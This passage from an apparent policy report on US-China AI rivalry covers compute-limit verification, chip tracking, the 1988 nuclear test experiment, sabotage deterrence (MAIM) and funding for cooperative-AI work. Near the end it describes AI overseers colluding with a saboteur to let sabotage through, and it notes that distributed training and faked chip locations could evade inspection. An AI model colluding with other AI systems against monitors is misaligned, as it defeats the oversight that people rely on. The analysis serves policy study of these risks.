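Satellites mostly detect data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

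Four of the eight proposals they compare set strict limits on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed above, the choice of limit largely determines whether satellites are useful for verification.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | Almost nothing unusual |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | Cooling like that of a hospital |
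| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Large, distinctive cooling equipment |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | A very large data centre |

These estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of searching for buildings. The supply chain is narrow because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a monitored site. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known locations, since a reply can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system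 would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s and a single state held them all, which is unlikely, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month.

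People may be the best source of information about hidden chips. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. If a secret project needs 50 people and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to report violations, an idea close to treaty-following agents. However, a state planning to cheat could remove that training.

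### Checking without learning too much

As Coe and Vaynman argued, inspections must expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack. A tool that raises the chance of detecting cheating without revealing the state's weaknesses helps meet both requirements.

Fingerprints and outside sensors protect secrets best, because inspectors can check whether the work matches what was declared without seeing a model or its data. But if there is a mismatch, inspectors will want to look more closely. Re-running the work requires a cluster that both sides trust. One side could supply and guard the chips while the other controlled what left the room, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure difficult to build.

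They also favour limits on the connections between chips. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the building but not access to code.

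On-site inspection is ready now, and more access can often substitute for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart stress, but this is the trade that states have found hardest to accept. Much of the value of verification research lies in developing technology that gives states the same assurance with fewer inspectors.

Even a list of data centres could help a rival choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues also consider locations less sensitive than models and algorithms, which a rival could use directly.

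### Two nuclear tests in 1988

Scientists from rival states have developed verification methods together before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Disagreement over how to measure the explosions delayed ratification.

In 1987 both governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the dispute by testing the methods on real explosions. Scientists from both countries took on-site measurements of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

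The American government wanted to use CORRTEX, which estimates the size of an explosion from how quickly its shock wave crushes a buried cable. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not a neutral judge, but the two sides agreed on rules that included this kind of measurement.

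The treaty was finally ratified on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) attributes this to the experiments' success. Its verification rules provided for on-site inspection of planned tests above 35 kilotons, and for seismic and shock-wave measurements of those above 50. The countries also agreed for the first time to share data about their testing programmes. The treaty helped prepare the way for negotiations on a complete test ban.

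Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measurement procedures. The two countries' weapons laboratories later cooperated in other areas. But the experiment took place during the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power, and the treaty had already been stalled for 14 years. Scientists removed a specific technical obstacle once both governments wanted it gone. This is weaker evidence that scientists could have made the governments want a treaty.

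For AI, each country could hide a small training run in one of its own data centres and let the other try to detect it with its instruments. Both would learn how well the instruments work without having to expose their best models.

### What could rivals work on together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint research in four areas would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

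| Area | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Verification methods | Exposing details of chips, or letting a rival plant a flaw that later hides its cheating |
| Shared protocols and standards | Letting a state push rules that favour its own companies |
| Shared computers and software | Helping a rival build dangerous systems, or giving it a chance to tamper |
| Tests of AI models | Revealing secrets about weapons or hacking, or methods that also improve a model |

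They judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on shared infrastructure and tests. Proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does not make the model any better. Joint development could also help both sides trust the result. To guard against planted flaws, they suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find weaknesses.

This ranking of risks is reasonable, but Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits. An area can be safe for rivals to cooperate on because it doesn't matter much. Verification probably does matter, since its absence can block an agreement that both sides want.

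Publishing all verification research is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such research could serve as a guide for people trying to evade verification. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods so that both sides can examine them, and keeping others secret so that a cheater can't prepare for all of them.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

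In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that uses many of these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building superintelligence with current techniques would probably lead to human extinction.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much compute. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

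Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and at first give inspectors continuous physical access. It would also restrict research that could make training cheaper or verification harder, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

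Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will for it does not yet exist. They accept that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, risking leaks of secrets, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They still favor it because they consider racing much more dangerous.

Their technical claim is plausible mainly because the treaty requires so much access. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the coalition can switch the chips off. These terms make up for immature instruments, but they also help explain the lack of political will. Better instruments would let more chips keep running with fewer inspectors in the buildings, which might make a similar treaty easier to accept.

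### Cheaper and more dispersed training

A group with 16 chips would take five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so that limit looks safe if each group works alone. But 20 groups working together with no loss of efficiency could do it in about three months, using chips that cost about $10 million in total. If being spread out halved their efficiency, 40 groups could do it in the same time.

Such cooperation is becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. The most capable models are much larger, so this doesn't show that a state could build one in the same way. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that some methods need so little communication that each site can appear to be doing no AI work. These methods also make limits on the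 connections between chips less effective.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A state that wanted to train it in 100 days would need 29,000 H100s now but only about 1,100 in three years. The site would shrink from one that satellites can usually find to one that looks like an ordinary building. The treaty would have to lower its compute limit each year, while violations became harder to detect.

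A limit on training also does not cover other ways of making AI more capable. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, improve an existing model with a little extra training, or let a finished model spend more computing on each question. *Beyond Training* points out that when someone runs a publicly released model on a private machine, there is no network operator to monitor it.

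Experiments such as Kimpson's suggest that inspectors may soon be able to check known chips without learning many secrets. But cheaper and more dispersed training makes unknown chips more dangerous, and better sensors can't help with those until someone finds them.

Cheaper monitoring could still give governments more time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the cost of monitoring lets a pause in AI development last until about month 32. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could permanently keep a given capability out of reach. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build such systems.

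## Which tools still work when one state is about to pull ahead?

Most of the tools described so far assume that the United States and China will both stay strong enough to punish each other for breaking promises. But AI might make one state dominant, and that state could ignore any treaty it had signed. Effort spent on lasting coexistence might then achieve nothing. Someone who expects this outcome could reasonably prefer to work on making the winner's AI safe.

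The risk of a preventive attack is probably highest just before a state becomes dominant, and a tool can lower that risk even if it is useless afterwards. Suppose one state is certain to dominate in five years, and the chance of an attack on it is 1 per cent in each of the first three years and 5 per cent in each of the last two. The total risk is about 12 per cent. A tool that halved the risk in each of the last two years would lower the total to about 8 per cent.

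Reassuring the weaker state could also make the winner's AI safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, halving the enmity between the teams would let the leader choose complete safety instead of running a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China's leaders might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. That would give them more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Yet CNAS also advises the American government to hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI,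 and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners may well be considering the same options.

### Why a leader's promise is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every important matter indefinitely. Such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that believes the United States could gain one might attack anyway.

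Patell and Guest see restraint as in the United States' own interest. It would give up the option of dominating its adversaries, but would face less risk of a very destructive war. It made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

In their model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by using the advantage against B, or aggressive, in which case it would benefit. B does not know which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. Suppose that each state would lose 20 in a war, and that if an aggressive A used its advantage, A would gain 80 and B would lose 100. The model covers four kinds of signal.

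| Signal | Example | When A bears the cost | Could it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Only if A tramples B | Yes, if the cost is at least 80 |
| Sunk cost | Paying now for research on AI that respects sovereignty | Now, whatever A does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Paying for that research every year | Later, whatever A does | No |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that A recovers by behaving well | Now, with a refund for restraint | Yes, if the deposit is at least 80 |

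Sunk costs often reveal a state's intentions in other crises, but not here. To avoid a war, A would accept a loss of up to 20 if it is restrained, but up to 100 if it is aggressive, because avoiding the war also lets an aggressive A gain 80 later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one.

Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking a promise outweighs the gains from domination. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefited. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to deal with it in future, and a dominant state may no longer need them. Penalties that seem large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

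The type shift problem is that A's leaders may change, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. B should hold back only if the chance of being trampled is no greater than

*cost of war to B / loss to B from being trampled = 20 / 100 = 20 per cent*

The paper applies this formula to the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, implicitly assuming that the penalty would not deter the new leaders. A penalty big enough to deter any plausible government would still work after a change of leaders, but it would also be the hardest to arrange.

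### Why a rival's uncertainty helps

Measures of restraint can more easily prevent an attack if B is unsure that A will ever be able to trample it. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that A would then get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that A would use it to trample B. The overall risk is 29 per cent, so B attacks. If measures of restraint lowered the 60 per cent to 40, the overall risk would fall just below 20 per cent and B would hold back. But if B were certain that A would gain the advantage, the same measures would leave the risk at 40 per cent.

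B may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's restraint only has to last until then. This is why Patell and Guest think several weak measures together could be enough under realistic conditions. But if a rival were certain of American dominance, they doubt that anything short of technical breakthroughs and a major political effort would reassure it.

Kreps, by contrast, argues that uncertainty is the main danger, because states that spend years unsure of what their rivals can do may miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Both claims can be true, because B is calmer if it doubts that dominance is possible but may attack too early if it can't tell whether dominance is a month or a decade away.

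Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its power. The American government has limited control over such claims, because companies attract investors by promising enormous changes. Its own officials sometimes add to the problem. Semafor reported that in May 2026, while planning talks with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI.

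### What could the United States offer?

Many of the political options could start now. The strongest technical ones depend on breakthroughs.

| Option | Kind | Does it need a breakthrough? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public promises | Political | No | An aggressive state would make the same promises |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Political | No | They may leave or change their minds |
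| More power for Congress over first strikes | Political | No | Presidents may find exceptions |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Political | No | Rivals may infer that new weapons are close |
| AI models trained to respect sovereignty | Technical | Only if the training must be impossible to evade | A government could retrain the models |
| Chips that block threatening capabilities | Technical | Yes | Ordinary AI research could still lead to new weapons |
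| Deposits held abroad | Mainly political | Probably not | The deposit may be too small, or the United States may take it back |
| Weapons that can only defend | Technical | Yes, except for simple limits | Either side may deceive the sensors |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | Technical | Yes | A false alarm could disable American forces |

The details of the political measures matter. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might have fallen outside it, because such a strike could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. For covert action, the president can sometimes inform only eight senior members of Congress, or report afterward. Closing these gaps would make it harder for one person to decide to overpower a rival, although Congress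 might agree with the decision.

The United States could offer a deposit, similar to a security bond, by housing a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid that penalty, the United States would have to strike the rival and the chips at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

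The size of the deposit is hard to choose. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 per cent of annual output today would then be worth only half a per cent. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest depositing something that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

Weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack would prevent a first strike if they made up most of the American arsenal. But they would need to detect an attack reliably, and both governments would have reasons to fool them. A missile that switches itself off over Chinese territory would be simpler, since it would only need to determine its own location.

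Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar penalty for AI might use a sensor that cuts the power to American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. However, a rival that could fake the signal could disable those data centres just before attacking.

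Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such deep limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. The United States would also have to prove that it had no undeclared AI systems and that its current systems would not help build unrestricted successors, which would raise all the difficulties of verification again.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

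A weaker state could also rely on its ability to sabotage the leader's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state would be deterred from trying to build superintelligence on its own because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would first interfere secretly with training runs and ultimately attack data centres.

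Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no state can trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence, so it is better to rely on threats than on promises. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately earning a rival's trust.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that the comparison fails because progress in AI is not as clear a trigger as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They also propose a trigger, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

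A rival would still have to notice the recursion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a recursion is under way, and that spies would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. Only about one alarm in four would be genuine, so a state that bombed data centres after a single alarm would usually be starting a war over a false one.

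Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states respond in stages, starting with warnings and mild interference, and talk regularly about where the limits lie. This is a sensible improvement. In the example, a second, independent alarm would raise the probability that the recursion is real to 84 per cent. But states may not have time to wait for one. Some critics fear that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years.

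Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could destroy the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues pointed out earlier that a state that abandons its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

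Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a saboteur does not have to destroy everything. The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a state could disrupt the supply of chips for months or years. A state that continued despite the threat of sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. This could give its rival time, but the delay only helps if the two sides use it to reach an agreement.

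They also reply, more broadly, that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. This is partly right, since a state that fears domination will consider sabotage whether or not the strategy has a name. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds the same result in a simple model of the race, where both states would grow fastest by cooperating but each chooses to sabotage the other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the race in the model less stable. So states may turn to sabotage by default, but this doesn't make it a good policy.

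IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction from the recommendation. For the prediction to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, China must act to prevent this, and the United States must back down. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of happening once any earlier steps had happened, the chance of all three would be 34 per cent. There would also be a 15 per cent chance that China acted and the United States did not back down, which could mean a major war.

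### Making an attack pointless

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and keep the ability to retaliate. Above all, it would make its society harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and rehearsing how to run essential services after a disruption.

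This plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances that neither side can turn into complete dominance. Mazarr expects biology and strategic decision-making, for example, to improve less than some other fields because they are so complex. If he is right, attacking the leader would be foolish, since there would be no single point after which it was too late. If AI research speeds itself up enough to create a large lead in a few months, resilience may still limit the damage from an attack, but promises not to attack would be much harder to keep.

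The plan would also do little to slow the race. If both states keep investing to avoid falling behind, each still has a reason to neglect safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the United States more resilient without trying to win or restrict the race.

Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants to protect them so that an attack would fail, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that this could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects well enough. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

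Some measures avoid this choice. Being able to tell who carried out a cyberattack deters attackers without threatening anyone, and backup power stations protect civilians without hiding an AI project. Mueller also recommends that the United States and China look for shared interests in reducing AI risks, because small benefits from cooperation make the status quo a little more attractive than an attack.

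### Before and after the balance shifts

The weaker state loses its bargaining power as the leader pulls away. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader three discoveries ahead preferred racing to sharing technology. So how long a tool takes to set up matters as much as how well it works.

| Tool | Must both sides stay strong? | Time to set up | Can it protect the weaker side after the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
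| Commitment devices | Not if someone else, or a machine, can impose the penalty | Months for new rules, probably years for special chips | Possibly, if the dominant state cannot disable or replace them |
| Mediators | No, but the weaker side will get worse terms | Months for software, perhaps years to earn trust | No |
| Hotlines | No | Months | No, but they can still prevent accidents |
| Treaties | Usually, unless other states can punish a breach | Often years | Only a little |

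**Commitment devices** are the only tool of the four that could in principle bind a state after it becomes dominant. The devices best suited to this, such as large deposits and purely defensive weapons, are the furthest from adoption. Weaker devices still matter because a rival that doubts American dominance needs less reassurance.

**Mediators** could help two unequal states reach a settlement, but a settlement reached before the shift in power would need a separate mechanism to keep it in force afterward. A mediator would be most useful for working out what the leading state should deposit or promise while the weaker state can still threaten to fight.

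**Hotlines** are the quickest tools to set up. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their officials in May 2026 to create a channel for further talks on AI. The September agreement followed about four months later, and in November Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A working channel could correct a false alarm about a recursion, but it couldn't reassure a state whose alarm was justified.

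**Treaties** can last between unequal states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but that treaty mainly restricts the weaker ones. A treaty can restrain the stronger state only if someone is able to punish that state for breaking it. Treaties can also be slow: the United States and the Soviet Union took 16 years to ratify their limit on underground nuclear tests. If dominance is only a few years away, a treaty may be useful mainly for delaying it.

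The weaker side's best protection may be a well-prepared nuclear force, which none of these tools provides. Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state safely invade or even coerce a rival that has one. The attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep their controls off computer networks. If he is right, China and the United States could each survive losing the race, and neither needs to start a war to avoid losing. The leader could help its rival believe this by not interfering with the rival's nuclear forces. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to depend much more on the leader's promises.

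## Where would one more researcher or grant make the most difference?

An extra grant would probably do the most good by funding unofficial talks, experiments on crisis communication, or verification instruments that both governments can test. Funding a new hotline, or bargaining skills that companies will give their AI systems anyway, would probably help least. This ranking depends on who already funds each kind of work, what would happen without the grant, and how much time is left.

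### Who already pays for what

The Cooperative AI Foundation received £2.37 million in 2024 and spent £1.73 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists six employees for that year. The foundation's largest source of income was a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures.

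A shortage of money does not seem to have held back the Foundation's research grants. In 2024, the Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total, yet ended the year with £2.72 million in cash. Either few applications were good or the reviewers were very strict. In both cases, a researcher with a strong proposal would have made more difference than another donation.

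By contrast, the Foundation fully funded only eight doctoral students, though it judged 30 per cent of its 150 fellowship applications, about 45, relevant and of high quality. Its next fellowship offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing but no longer covers tuition or living costs, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. A donor who wants more people in the field could pay those costs.

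Much larger sums have since become available. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced grants of up to $1 million each. ARIA, a British government research agency, also has its own programme for AI agents that coordinate securely, backed by nearly £50 million, according to its *Funded projects*.

Little of this money funds work on relations between governments. The June call covers test environments, networks of agents, systems for identity and commitment, and oversight. None of the 12 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed by December 2024 was about rivalry between states. ARIA has dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of its programme, according to its *scaling trust programme thesis*. Some of the results may still be useful to inspectors. For example, one ARIA project is developing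 models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. But someone would have to adapt such work for use between rival states, which is not among the priorities listed in the June call.

Unofficial diplomacy receives even less money. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that Track II and Track 1.5 talks involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. A grant of $500,000 would increase that total by between an eighth and a half. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of these talks and asks donors for money to support them, so it has an interest in describing them as underfunded.

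A field can also have a small budget because few grants in it are worth making. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* found that little philanthropy targets this competition, but it lists as the biggest concern whether philanthropy could change anything. States have strong incentives to compete, and some people inside them gain by encouraging it. Even if a grant pays for a Chinese expert to fly to a meeting, officials in Beijing may not listen to the expert afterwards.

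### Governments spend more, but not on AI

The American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has $2.4 billion for nonproliferation in fiscal year 2026 and has requested about the same for 2027. It has also asked to raise weapons spending from $24.2 billion to $27.4 billion (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet*, 2026). No private grant could add noticeably to these budgets. But the nonproliferation money is for nuclear work, so a donor who funds similar work on AI would not be duplicating it.

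The State Department, which negotiates treaties, cut its Washington-based staff by about 15 per cent in 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Hundreds laid off in State Department overhaul* (2025). The administration has asked Congress to provide 26.8 per cent less for diplomacy, foreign aid and related programmes in 2027 than it did in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*.

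The department also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reported that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity. A more hopeful analysis from the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials responsible for particular regions had long sidelined arms control and that the reform could give it more influence.

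DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together. DiNanno's combined annual budget of $9.1 billion also covers military aid, counterterrorism and work against drug trafficking, so it is a poor guide to spending on arms control.

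The cuts may have created a hiring opportunity. Alex Bell, a former official, said the department had lost key experts on nuclear testing and verification, according to a news report that OAIMA, a trade association, reposted. A foundation could hire some of them to work with AI engineers, who rarely know what makes an inspection acceptable to a government. A few hires would be a large change for such a small field. The research team at GovAI, a leading AI policy institute, grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

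### Why not pay for another hotline?

Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?* advises philanthropists that new hotlines probably have little value, because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them, including the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan. The new AI incident channel strengthens this argument, since the United States and China agreed to it themselves.

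Founders Pledge recommends funding, in this order, studies of whether hotlines work, unofficial talks about how each government understands them, and research on links that could survive a war. A link that keeps working during a nuclear war could save a great many lives, but only if someone answers it, so finding out why China has ignored calls should come before buying sturdier equipment.

The experiment suggested earlier, a crisis game in which only some groups have a direct link, would be fairly cheap. Suppose half the games without a link end in war, and the link lowers this to 30 per cent. Researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games, so the new game would have to be much shorter.

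If the link lowered the figure only to 45 per cent, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 games of each kind. An experiment of a practical size could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one. It also couldn't show how presidents behave, but it would still be better evidence than the historical record.

### Will useful AI learn to cooperate anyway?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the objection to Dafoe that companies might produce cooperative AI without help from any charity. An agent that cannot cooperate is bad at its job, so customers will pay for one that can. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out for itself how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people do.

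Dafoe agrees that some cooperative skill will be a by-product of almost any AI development. The bet is that early investment will make AI systems better at cooperating by the time they become powerful than they would otherwise have been. Dafoe compares this to getting the seat belt earlier.

On this view, we should credit a grant only with the time it saves. If a tool would remove 3 per cent of the harm from the race each year, and a grant makes the tool available four months sooner, the grant removes 1 per cent of one year's harm.

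The reply therefore holds better for some tools than for others. Companies have good reason to build agents that get good deals for their customers, but much less reason to build a mediator that both the American and Chinese governments could inspect. In its June call, the Foundation likewise expects market forces to solve some problems between agents but not others. Dafoe also favours shared tests of cooperative skill, which give many research groups a target but may not be worth the effort for the group that builds them.

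Dafoe distinguishes cooperative skill from niceness. Today's chatbots are pleasant to their users, but a government would want a negotiator that served its interests faithfully. A chatbot's pleasantness is therefore weak evidence that two such negotiators, working for rival governments, would reach a deal.

Dafoe calls a more ambitious version of the objection the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as AI approaches general intelligence, it will become so good at cooperating that AI systems can solve the world's coordination problems. Dafoe attributes the case for it to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. If it is true, people could concentrate on making AGI safe and leave those coordination problems to AI.

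Dafoe doubts it, partly because of the unfamiliar goals and hidden flaws discussed earlier. An AI negotiator also has little reason to let the other side inspect its internal workings. Dafoe thinks AI systems may cooperate less well than people, and wants researchers to measure whether they are getting better or worse at it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives little reason to worry less about an AI race. Governments would have to let the machines settle the dispute, and the risk of a preventive attack may peak before such machines exist.

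Some people in AI safety would prefer AI to develop cooperative skill late. They would like it to become superhuman in fields such as materials science while remaining an amateur at dealing with people, because they think humans could then manage it more easily. Dafoe directs people interested in this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He replies that rapid technical progress would cause disruptions that societies could not handle without better cooperation.

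Neither side has much evidence yet. A donor who is unsure could fund verification sensors, which help states keep agreements without making any AI system more persuasive.

### Who loses when cooperation works?

Cooperation benefits those who cooperate but may harm others. Dafoe's examples include criminals who work together and students who share answers on a test. An agreement between the United States and China could reserve the best AI for those two countries, which would lower the risk of war between them but leave other countries poorer and easier to coerce.

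Dafoe still expects better cooperation to do more good than harm, as global trade does even though some people lose from it. This is a reasonable guess, but traders who lose one partner can often find another, whereas a country cut off from advanced AI by both leading states might have no other source.

In 2026, the Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore can influence the development of AI. The call includes work on helping the great powers coordinate, and it suggests that these countries could act as neutral parties in verifying an agreement. That role would give them some influence over a deal that might otherwise ignore them.

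People could also be left out if AI systems come to prefer one another as partners because they can bargain with one another faster and more reliably than with humans.

A simple calculation shows how much damage collusion, the other drawback that worries Dafoe, could do. Suppose that three AI overseers each miss 10 per cent of attempts at sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one attempt in 1,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that they are colluding with the saboteur, the figure rises to about 5.1 per cent:

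*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051*

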